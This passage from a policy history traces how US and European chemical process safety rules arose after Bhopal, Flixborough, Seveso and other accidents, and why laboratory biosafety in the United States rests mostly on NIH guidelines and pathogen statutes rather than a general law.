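The House of Representatives was then renewing Superfund, whose taxes had expired in September 1985. Representative Bob Edgar of Pennsylvania offered an amendment that would make factories report their yearly emissions of chemicals linked to cancer and other slow-developing illnesses, as well as those that poison people immediately. The House adopted it that December by 212 to 211. The amendment seems unlikely to have passed in a year with no chemical leak in the news, though almost anything could have decided so close a vote,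 and nobody can show that the Institute leak did.

The resulting statute, the right-to-know law of 1986, also required states to set up local committees to plan for chemical emergencies. It produced an official list of extremely hazardous substances, and four years later Congress pointed OSHA to that list as a source of chemicals for its rule.

### Phillips and the Clean Air Act

Engineers had meanwhile worked out most of what a safety rule would need to contain. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers began a process safety project in February 1985, two months after Bhopal. By September it had set up a Center for Chemical Process Safety with nearly 40 founding companies, and in 1989 the centre published 12 elements of a good process safety programme. Organization Resources Counselors, a consultancy that worked for large employers, had sent OSHA recommendations in December 1988. Senators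 were also drafting legislation, and in February 1988 the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, wrote to them about how a similar board for chemical accidents would divide the work with the existing one.

On 23 October 1989 a contractor's crew was clearing a blocked pipe on a reactor at the Phillips Petroleum plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, when a valve opened and released a huge cloud of flammable gas, which caught fire within about two minutes. The explosion killed 23 people and injured 132, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000). OSHA published a proposed rule less than nine months later, on 17 July 1990. An explosion at an ARCO chemical plant in nearby Channelview had killed 17 people on 5 July, surely too late to have influenced the text.

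Judging by the dates, OSHA seems to have been moved more by the deaths at the Phillips plant in Texas than by those in Bhopal, India. But Bhopal had started the technical work, so OSHA had something to propose after the Phillips explosion.

Congress acted four months after the proposal. The Clean Air Act Amendments, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 15 November 1990, dealt mainly with smog, acid rain and toxic air pollution. The bill passed the House by 401 to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10. The provisions on chemical accidents were a small part of it, so nobody had to assemble a majority for chemical safety alone.

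Section 304 of the Act gave OSHA the twelve-month deadline and the 14 required elements described earlier. It protected workers, because OSHA's powers extend only to workplaces. Section 112(r) gave the EPA the job of protecting the public outside the plant. The EPA had until 15 November 1993 to issue "reasonable regulations" that would prevent accidental releases "to the greatest extent practicable", and the two agencies had to coordinate their requirements. Section 112(r) also placed a general duty on plant owners to identify hazards and run a safe facility, which applied even before the EPA issued any rule.

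The Act also created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes. The board can issue rules requiring companies to report accidents to it, but it cannot set safety requirements for plants or fine anybody. The U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* records that the committee wanted the board to be independent because an agency that both writes the rules and investigates accidents is unlikely to admit quickly that its rules were inadequate, and tends to look for violations and neglect causes that no rule covered.

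The committee's second reason was its doubt that the EPA would use a purely discretionary power over chemical accidents "at all". It considered forcing the agency to act through deadlines and lists of hazards, but thought that so much detail might be counterproductive at that stage. Instead, it proposed a board whose public recommendations the EPA would have to answer. The final Act contained both the board and the deadlines, which was fortunate because the board had no money to start work until 1998, after both agencies had issued their rules.

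### What a plant has to do

OSHA published its final rule on 24 February 1992. Whether the rule covers a plant depends on what the plant holds. The list names more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals, each with its own threshold, and 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid also brings a plant in. (Flammable liquids in ordinary unpressurised storage tanks mostly do not count.)

The employer first records how toxic and reactive the chemicals are, the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure, and what the equipment is made of. A team, which must include at least one employee who knows the process, then does a process hazard analysis, a methodical search for what could go wrong. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, the team asks what would happen in each pipe and vessel if there were too much flow, no flow, or a rise in temperature. The employer must promptly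 address the findings, record how it resolved each one, and repeat the analysis at least every five years.

The employer must also certify every year that its operating procedures are current, and at least every three years it must give operators refresher training and audit its own compliance. Welding and other "hot work" near a covered process require a permit. Plant owners must check contractors' safety records and tell contractors about the hazards, an issue to which the Phillips disaster had drawn attention.

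The failures at Bhopal correspond closely to particular requirements.

| What went wrong at Bhopal | What the OSHA rule requires |
|---|---|
| The plant moved the tank's refrigeration elsewhere | A written procedure for managing any change to equipment or chemicals |
| Corrosion had disabled the flare tower | Regular inspection and testing of critical equipment |
| The water curtain could not handle a large leak | An analysis of what happens if safeguards fail |
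| Managers did not act on problems that inspections had found | A documented resolution of every finding from the hazard analysis |
| Staff cuts and high turnover | Initial and refresher training for everyone who operates the process |

The rule requires employers to find the hazards, choose the safeguards and show that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which mostly means private codes. It specifies almost no technical limits, such as a pipe thickness or a maximum pressure. This approach suits an industry in which no two plants are alike. It also means that inspectors can easily see whether a hazard analysis exists but need real expertise to judge its quality.

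Employers had until May 1994 to finish a quarter of their hazard analyses and until May 1997 to finish all of them. Any adequate analysis done since May 1987 counted, so companies that had adopted the engineers' advice early had less left to do.

The EPA issued its rule in June 1996. For the more dangerous processes, its accident prevention requirements are essentially the same as OSHA's. To protect neighbours, the EPA also requires a plant to work out its worst-case release, list its accidents over the past five years, plan its emergency response with local services, and send the EPA a summary called a risk management plan. Simpler processes have lighter duties. Very few duties apply to a process that has had no harmful release off the site in five years and has no school, hospital or other public place within reach of its worst-case release.

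### What the order added

Before the president signed the Act, OSHA had the legal power to write this rule, had proposed one, and had scheduled the first public hearing for 27 November 1990. It would quite possibly have finished a process safety rule on its own.

An agency can let a proposed rule sit for years while it deals with objections, or abandon it. OSHA's proposal drew more than 175 comments and almost 4,000 pages of hearing testimony, but Congress's deadline made delay unlawful. OSHA missed the deadline by about three months and issued the final rule 19 months after proposing it. After the Imperial Sugar explosion, with no order from Congress, OSHA began work on a combustible dust rule in 2009 and dropped it eight years later. The two hazards differ in many ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but the same agency was working under the same procedures in both cases.

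The EPA issued its rule more than two and a half years late. OSHA already had a draft rule when Congress set its deadline, but the EPA first had to choose the chemicals and thresholds, which took until January 1994. Deadlines seem to work best when an agency has already done most of the drafting.

The order also set the rule's minimum content, a list of 14 elements. OSHA could not leave out a listed element, such as consulting employees on hazard analyses, even if an industry group objected. It could add requirements, and it added hot work permits and audits every three years. No later administration can remove any of the 14 elements from the rule without a new act of Congress.

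The most important addition was the EPA's role. Toxic gas that drifts into a town is mostly outside OSHA's jurisdiction, and before 1990 the EPA had no clear power to prescribe how plants should prevent such releases. Congress's order probably brought the rule protecting workers sooner and made it more durable, and it created the duty to protect people who live near plants.

### Europe legislated first

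Britain and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had both dealt with this hazard before Bhopal. On 1 June 1974 an explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire killed 28 people. Staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that no qualified engineer had properly designed, and the pipe gave way. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act less than two months later, but the bill was already under consideration and followed the recommendations of a committee that had reported in 1972. The explosion's more specific effect was the creation of an expert committee on major hazards, which spent years working out how to identify dangerous sites and control what companies could build around them.

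On 10 July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, a very persistent poison. Nobody died at the time, but almost 200 people, many of them children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. The authorities evacuated more than 700 people, and farmers lost tens of thousands of animals. The company took more than a week to tell the authorities that the cloud contained dioxin.

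The Community adopted the Seveso Directive on 24 June 1982. A directive binds member states, which must pass their own laws to carry it out. This one required them to make companies identify their major accident hazards, take adequate precautions, plan for emergencies and report accidents. Operators of the most dangerous sites also had to send the authorities a detailed safety report and make sure people living nearby knew what to do in an accident. The Community amended the directive in 1987 and 1988, after Bhopal and a warehouse fire near Basel that poisoned the Rhine, and replaced it in 1996 and again in 2012.

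A binding process safety directive followed the Seveso release by 71 months, and Congress's order in the Clean Air Act followed Bhopal by the same interval. The match is a coincidence, but both took much longer than the fast American statutes, which passed within two years. No process safety bill was waiting when either disaster struck, and experts had to work out what good process safety consisted of before a legislature could require it.

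The European and American rules require similar work from a plant but differ in supervision. Under the Seveso system, the authorities receive and examine the full safety report for a high-risk site. An American plant keeps its hazard analyses on site, shows them to OSHA on request, and sends the EPA a summary, so the American system depends more heavily on visits by inspectors.

### Texas City and the accident figures

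On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit after maintenance. The liquid overflowed through a vent into the open air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All 15 were contractors in or near temporary trailers that BP had parked close to the unit.

The OSHA rule had covered this refinery for almost 13 years. It required a safety review before startup, working instruments, up-to-date procedures and a check on changes such as placing trailers near the unit. The Chemical Safety Board found failures in all four. It also found that federal OSHA had carried out only nine planned, comprehensive inspections under the rule nationwide between 1995 and 2005, none of them at a refinery. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million and in 2007 began a national programme of refinery inspections. BP also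 pleaded guilty to a felony under section 112(r) and paid a $50 million fine, a far heavier criminal penalty than the workplace safety law allows for a death.

Texas City shows that a binding rule can go largely unenforced for a decade. It is little evidence of the rule's average effect, which is hard to measure. Plants first sent the EPA their accident histories in 1999, so nobody has a comparable count for the years before the OSHA rule. The rules also took effect almost everywhere at once, so there is no obvious group of uncovered plants to compare with.

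Two recent federal accident counts show opposite trends. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) shows that reportable accidents at plants under its rule fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of plants fell only slightly, so the rate dropped from about 1.2 accidents per 100 plants to 0.7. The Chemical Safety Board's count, which began in March 2020 and covers serious accidents at a wider range of sites, rose from 83 in 2021 to 133 in 2025, according to Painting & Coating Industry's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026). The trade magazine notes that the board's data do not show how many of those accidents happened at plants under the EPA rule, or why the number rose. Some of the increase could come from companies getting used to a new reporting duty.

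Chemical accidents still cause substantial harm. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a campaign group's summary of industry reports since 2004, lists more than 2,800 incidents at covered plants, 113 deaths and about 764,000 people told to evacuate or stay indoors. That is about five deaths a year across more than 11,000 plants. The rules may well have helped keep deaths that low, but these figures can't show whether they did.

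### The EPA rule since 2013

The core of both rules has barely changed since the 1990s. What the EPA adds beyond the core has changed with each new president.

The first big addition followed the fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, in April 2013. President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety that August. The EPA asked for ideas in 2014, proposed amendments in March 2016 and issued them on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump took office. The process took almost four years, even though the EPA already had all the power it needed. The amendments required some refineries, paper mills and chemical plants to study safer technology, and made plants that had an accident hire outside auditors. They did not add ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded at West, to the list of covered chemicals.

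Within weeks, companies petitioned the EPA to reconsider the amendments. The agency postponed them, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the postponement was unlawful. But the EPA rescinded most of the new accident prevention requirements in December 2019, before plants had to comply with them. Most of the 2017 rule never went into effect, according to the EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

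Under President Biden, the EPA restored many of the requirements in March 2024 and went further. Every refinery and chemical plant with a higher-risk process had to study safer alternatives. Some also had to adopt at least one practical safety measure, including plants with a previous accident, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas. Plants had until 10 May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 requirements.

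A 2019 accident at a Philadelphia refinery showed the danger of hydrogen fluoride. A corroded pipe burst and released more than 5,000 pounds of the chemical, and the Chemical Safety Board credited "favorable wind conditions" with sparing the neighbourhood, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026).

In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, the EPA said it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to undo much of it. Companies would have to study safer technology only for new processes, not for existing ones. The EPA would require outside audits only after two accidents in five years, or not at all. It would also drop requirements on workers' power to stop dangerous work. The agency estimates that companies would save about $235 million to $242 million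 a year, mostly by not having to install safer technology.

The EPA's main argument is that accidents were already falling before the 2024 rule, and that no specific data show that its requirements would reduce them further. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) replies that data from before the rule took effect cannot show whether it works or whether it is needed. Those data cannot show whether the rule works, but they do bear on whether it is needed, since a falling accident rate affects how much more regulation is worth paying for. The network also points out that the same data include 335 accidents with effects outside the plant over ten years, which is hard to call a success.

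New Jersey already requires plants to consider safer technology. In 2019 the EPA compared places with such requirements to the rest of the country, found that their accident rates were no lower, and cited this as a reason to repeal the 2017 version of its rule. In 2022 it looked again and found that New Jersey's plants in the relevant industries had between zero and two accidents a year, too few to support any conclusion. The second analysis is more careful, and it leaves the EPA without good evidence for or against the requirement.

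The legal dispute is about the wording of section 112(r). The EPA stresses that Congress asked for "reasonable" regulations and for coordination with OSHA, whose rule contains none of the 2024 additions. The attorneys general of 19 states and the District of Columbia stress the phrase "to the greatest extent practicable". They argue in *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) that most of the danger comes from ageing existing plants, which the proposal would exempt from the technology study. Courts have accepted that the EPA may amend the programme if it gives good reasons, so a challenge would probably depend on how good those reasons are.

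Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the EPA had received about 31,000 comments when the comment period closed in May. The EPA said it aimed to issue a final rule in late 2026, but it had not announced one by early December. Until it does, the 2024 rule remains in force and plants face the May 2027 date. The White House has tried to close the Chemical Safety Board, but Congress has kept funding it.

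## Laboratory biosafety: guidelines in place of a statute

No federal statute sets general safety requirements for biological laboratories. More than a decade before Congress ordered OSHA to regulate chemical plants, committees in both chambers approved bills to regulate gene-splicing laboratories, but neither bill reached the floor. Biologists had raised the alarm about this work themselves, and NIH had already made their precautions a condition of its grants. The laws Congress later passed on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens were a response to bioterrorism.

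### A moratorium and a conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He then planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

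Gene splicing soon became much easier, when researchers in California found an enzyme that cuts DNA in a way that leaves sticky ends, so that pieces from different organisms will join. Biologists heard about it in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy set up a committee led by Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. It also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

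That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, reconstructs it partly from the tapes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg picked the participants, about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

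The participants spent most of their time on containment. Physical containment keeps organisms in with barriers such as airlocks and safety cabinets. Biological containment uses bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Few of the people deciding how much of each to require had worked with epidemic diseases. When a British bacteriologist asked one panel which members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, they admitted they had too little experience.

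On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen if the scientists failed to agree. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, discussed negligence suits and workers' compensation, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thought the lawyers made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, however, worried that detailed recommendations were in danger of "crystallizing into legislation".

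The organisers wrote a statement overnight. It allowed most experiments to resume under precautions matched to their estimated risk but held back the most dangerous ones. When Berg called for a vote on the last day, only four or five people opposed it, among them Lederberg and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The next day a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

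The participants never formally discussed an open letter in which the activist group Science for the People doubted that molecular biologists were capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". They were settling safety rules for their own work, and most of the people who might bear the risk had no say. But they accepted restrictions that slowed their own research before anyone had shown that it was dangerous, which the chemical industry had not done before Bhopal.

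### The search for a law that covered everyone

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary bench, to P4, with airlocks and protective clothing. They assigned experiments to these levels, prohibited a few outright, and applied only to research that NIH supported. Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations largely because he expected to revise them often. But in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he concedes that NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and that they stayed practically frozen for the first two and a half years.

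Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford in July 1976 asking him to extend the guidelines to all research, public and private. Ford's administration set up a committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson. The agencies that funded research quickly agreed to apply the guidelines to their own grants. The committee then asked lawyers from the regulatory agencies whether any existing statute could cover everyone else.

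In his *Summary Statement* to a Senate subcommittee, Fredrickson (1977) reported that lawyers had examined four laws in detail. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protected workers but left out employees of state governments, which run many of the country's research universities. The Toxic Substances Control Act, passed only in 1976, exempted small quantities of chemicals used for research from its main notice requirement. The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act dealt with shipping. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act let the health secretary make rules to stop the spread of communicable disease, but nobody had shown that spliced genes could cause any. The lawyers concluded that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all the research.

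The committee therefore recommended a new statute in March 1977, under which the government would license laboratories and register projects. The statute would cover any "production or use" of recombinant DNA, so that nobody would have to decide where research stopped and manufacturing began.

### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted a ban. That summer the council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, later extended it by four months, and appointed a board of residents to study the question.

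The board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines, and in February 1977 the council adopted them as a city ordinance. This made the guidelines, which elsewhere were only a condition of funding, law for any laboratory in Cambridge, whoever funded it. The city also set up its own biohazards committee to review experiments and visit laboratories.

Other places considered stricter measures. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after biologists lobbied hard against it. At Harvard the moratorium left lasting resentment. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a report for the student newspaper, describes laboratory workers who believed the moratorium had kept them from making a discovery that a Californian team made in the spring of 1977.

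These local laws gave many scientists a reason to want a federal one. Maxine Singer (1977), a molecular biologist at NIH who had helped organise Asilomar, warned a colleague about the tangle of rules that would follow if every locality wrote its own. She also wanted the NIH guidelines to apply to all research, including research in private industry.

### The bills of 1976 to 1979

Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research until its risks were assessed. Kennedy introduced the administration's version on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it. His bill moved regulation from the health department to a national commission of 11 members,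 six of them not biologists, which would license and inspect laboratories. Violators could face fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 *Reason* article hostile to the bill. The Senate's human resources committee approved the bill that July.

In the House, Representative Paul Rogers of Florida drafted a bill that left the health secretary in charge and gave local committees much of the work. Scientific societies preferred it. In August 1977, Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that more than two dozen scientific groups had agreed on principles for legislation and that the House bill met most of them. The societies were still mostly debating which law Congress should pass.

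The universities disagreed with Kennedy mainly over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state and local ones. Kennedy wanted Cambridge and other places to remain free to set stricter rules, while the universities wanted one national standard. Stanford's genetics department complained in a letter to Kennedy that if every town reopened the debate, "the question of reasonable standards of safety remains indeterminate" (Stanford University, 1977). Harvard lobbied hard and, according to Chira, withdrew its support from the House bill when an amendment weakened the override. Rogers later restored the override. A White House aide said the administration liked what Cambridge had done and would "hate to override the work of the community", but might accept a moderate preemption clause.

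A law that did not preempt local rules would have done little for the universities. They already followed the guidelines, so it would have added federal inspectors to the local ones. Strong preemption, however, lost the bill the support of Kennedy, its most powerful sponsor, and nobody found wording that both he and the universities would support.

### The scientists change their minds

While senators and universities argued, many scientists were concluding that the danger was much smaller than they had feared. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had answered the 1974 moratorium with a 16-page memorandum calling for tighter restrictions. In April 1977 he sent Fredrickson a long letter with evidence for loosening them. In June, infection specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, thought it very unlikely that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories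 used, could become an epidemic germ. K-12 had been grown in laboratories since the 1920s.

That same month the Gordon Conference, which had raised the alarm in 1973, sent Congress a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. According to Reason, 137 attendees signed it. Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise in public policy had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the history of science magazine Distillations. Kennedy put his bill aside around the end of September. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited the scientists' campaign in the press and Congress.

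Critics suspected that the scientists had accepted the evidence because it suited them. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, accused NIH of weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", and pointed out that it had no programme for measuring the risks. He had a fair point about the timing. NIH's most direct test checked whether DNA from a mouse virus could still infect mice when bacteria carried it, but it produced results only after Kennedy had given way, so legislators had to decide without them. The scientists turned out to be right, and the test found the DNA far less infectious than the virus itself.

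Meanwhile, a breach of the guidelines showed how weak enforcement was. In the autumn of 1977, news broke that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier NIH had not yet certified. The team had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the university had been slow to investigate, and NIH learned of the breach from a journalist. Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned the scientists and Fredrickson at a hostile hearing in November. Nobody had fallen ill, and Kennedy's bill did not advance.

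The last serious attempt was a more modest bill. According to *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a summary that House staff member Burke Zimmerman wrote for the subcommittee, it would have applied the guidelines' technical requirements to every laboratory for two years, with inspections and a civil penalty of $5,000. A town could keep a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. The bill left enforcement to the health secretary and created a commission to study policy, with no power to regulate. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill. Two House committees approved it in the spring of 1978, but that Congress ended without passing it.

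Writers give different reasons for the failure of the gene-splicing bills. Zimmerman blamed scientists who misunderstood administrative law and the many amendments about procedure. Xconomy's article partly blames hostility between Rogers and Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee. Fredrickson says only that legislators lost enthusiasm during 1977 and 1978. The scientists' opposition cannot be the whole explanation, since the House committees approved a bill after most of the campaign was over, though by then its supporters had lost their urgency. The drug bill of 1933 had also stalled over jurisdiction and clauses that mattered to a few interests, until a hundred people died. The gene-splicing bills stalled in much the same way, but no accident followed to revive them.

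Industry had also given Congress less reason to act. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies had chosen to follow the guidelines by 1982. Some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, voluntarily sent their plans to NIH's advisory committee. When NIH revised the guidelines at the end of 1978, Joseph Califano, the health secretary, asked the FDA, the EPA and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to companies. According to the National Library of Medicine, these agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. Johnson, writing at the time, says that companies complied voluntarily and that the guidelines did not cover research without federal money. Johnson's account seems more accurate.

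Stevenson tried again in January 1980, with a bill that would only have required laboratories not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on it. By July 1981 NIH had exempted most research with K-12, which made up about 80% of all the experiments.

### Britain uses its workplace safety law

British scientists worked under advice much like NIH's, and in 1976 the government set up a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to review their experiments. The group included trade union nominees as well as scientists. Fredrickson noted that the Americans wrote a long code, while the British started with minimum rules and let the rest develop case by case.

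Britain then made part of this system binding. Regulations that took effect on 1 August 1978 required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both the advisory group and the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety inspectorate. Ministers made the regulations under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, so Parliament did not have to pass a new statute. The Act covered both universities and companies and protected the public as well as workers. It gave ministers the kind of power that the American committee had looked for and failed to find. Britain also had no dispute over preemption, because its local councils lacked the lawmaking power that Cambridge had used.

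The two countries differed less than the word "binding" suggests. The regulations mostly required notification, and the advisory group's containment recommendations were still advice. But a laboratory that ignored them risked prosecution under the Act's general duties.

An accident soon tested the general duties. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease, and she died in September. The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, but a court acquitted it the following year because the prosecution could not prove how the virus had reached her. In 1981 the government made regulations that required laboratories to give notice before working with the most dangerous pathogens, which, as with gene splicing, it could do without a new Act.

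### Plague by post

American legislators treated pathogens very differently once someone might use them as weapons. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with links to white supremacists, used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection in Maryland. Its staff shipped the vials, then became suspicious when Harris called to complain about the delay. No federal law stopped a private citizen from owning plague bacteria, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over the order.

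Congress dealt with the gap in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which President Clinton signed in April 1996. The law was mainly a response to the Oklahoma City bombing, and pathogens were a small part of it, much as chemical accidents were a small part of the Clean Air Act Amendments. It required the health secretary to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they already held one, such as anthrax, and never sent it anywhere.

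In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October, made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not justified by research or another peaceful purpose. It also barred some people, including felons and fugitives, from handling listed agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 requires anyone who possesses a listed agent to register with the government. The FBI checks everyone with access, and an organisation that breaks the rules can face a civil penalty of up to $500,000.

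These laws also introduced binding biosafety requirements, almost as a by-product. Under the regulations that carry out the 2002 act, a registered laboratory must have a written biosafety plan and report any release or theft immediately. The rules apply to private companies and universities, whether or not they receive grants. Much of what Kennedy wanted for gene splicing in 1977, including registration, inspection and fines, became law for a short list of organisms.

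Several differences between the two cases probably mattered. The danger in 2001 was no longer hypothetical, and it came from criminals instead of respected scientists at universities in members' districts. The law also left most biologists alone because it regulated only the agents on a list. This reliance on a list is its main weakness as a safety measure, since a modified organism can be dangerous without being listed.

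### The health workers' unions

Laboratory workers got binding protection against one group of infections because unions representing hospital employees pushed for it. In September 1986 the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, a large public-sector union, petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard against hepatitis B, a liver infection that spreads through blood. Other unions with members in hospitals joined within days. OSHA declined to issue an emergency standard but began ordinary rulemaking and published a proposal in May 1989.

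Congress then set a deadline, as it had for process safety. A spending law of November 1991 gave OSHA until 1 December to finish the rule, and provided that the proposed version would take effect if OSHA missed the deadline. OSHA published the final rule on 6 December. It requires employers whose workers might come into contact with blood to write a plan to control exposure, supply protective equipment and offer free vaccination against hepatitis B. Laboratories that grow or concentrate hepatitis B or HIV for research have additional duties, including special training and containment equipment. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent about 200 deaths a year.

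The unions could point to members who were already dying, which no campaigner on recombinant DNA could do. Their members could also complain without permission from the professors who ran the research. In gene-splicing laboratories, the people closest to any hazard were mostly students, technicians and young scientists. The Harvard Crimson reported that junior faculty members risked their careers by objecting to senior colleagues' experiments. Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology who dropped out of the controversy, said that "all of us were feeling very pressured".

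The table sets the main measures side by side.

| Measure | Year | What prompted it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines | 1976 | Scientists' own warnings | Institutions with NIH money for the work |
| Cambridge ordinance | 1977 | Alarm over Harvard and MIT | Every laboratory in the city |
| British genetic manipulation regulations | 1978 | Scientists' warnings | Anyone doing the work in Britain |
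| OSHA bloodborne pathogens rule | 1991 | Infected health workers and union petitions | Employers of exposed workers |
| Antiterrorism act | 1996 | Plague purchase, Oklahoma City bombing | Laboratories that transfer listed agents |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 2001 | Terrorist attacks, including the anthrax letters | Anyone who possesses biological agents |
| Bioterrorism act | 2002 | Anthrax letters | Anyone who possesses listed agents |

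Of the federal American measures, only the NIH guidelines responded to the risk of an accident that had not yet happened, and only they depend on funding for their force. This is a small set of cases, and the OSHA case involved both steady harm and organised workers. The hepatitis deaths alone might not have led to a rule, since health workers had been catching the disease for decades before their unions petitioned.

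### Whether the guidelines were enough

The best argument for the guidelines is that the feared epidemic never came and the research went ahead. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, makes this case in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines together set the research back by two or three years at most. NIH could relax its requirements as evidence came in, and did so repeatedly between 1979 and 1982. It could also punish researchers. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation in 1980, NIH penalised his existing grants and limited new ones for three years.

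A statute might have been harder to loosen than guidelines, depending on its terms. The 1978 House bill would have expired after two years and let the secretary exempt safe experiments by order. NIH's guidelines were slower to change in their first two and a half years than that bill would have been.

The good record is also weak evidence of how well the guidelines would contain a serious hazard. If K-12 could hardly infect anyone, laboratories would have had few dangerous accidents under strict rules, loose rules or none. Walters and Fredrickson, who both helped to run the system, acknowledge flaws in it.

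Walters attributes the success partly to federal funding, which paid for most of this research in the 1970s, so nearly everyone had a grant to lose. That is less true now. According to the figures he quotes, industry spent $6.2 billion on medical and health research in 1986, slightly less than the federal government's $6.8 billion, but by 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion. Those totals include much work that involves no dangerous organisms, but they show how far the government's influence as a funder had shrunk.

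The FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture regulate many biotechnology products, OSHA's general duty clause covers private employers, and the pathogen statutes cover anyone who holds a listed agent. But a private laboratory that works with unlisted organisms and takes no federal money may still have no detailed biosafety rule to follow. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. Federal prosecutors had no general biosafety law under which to charge the man who ran it. They charged him with selling misbranded medical tests and lying to the FDA.

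Accidents are also easy to miss. Laboratories must report some incidents with recombinant organisms to NIH, and any release of a listed agent to the agencies that regulate it. They must also tell OSHA of any work-related infection that kills an employee or puts one in hospital. But no federal agency collects reports of all laboratory infections, so nobody knows how common they are. Chira writes that in the late 1970s Harvard filed a report on experiments by one researcher, Charles Thomas, only after a local citizen had complained to NIH. Investigations later found that he had essentially followed the guidelines but lacked NIH's approval.

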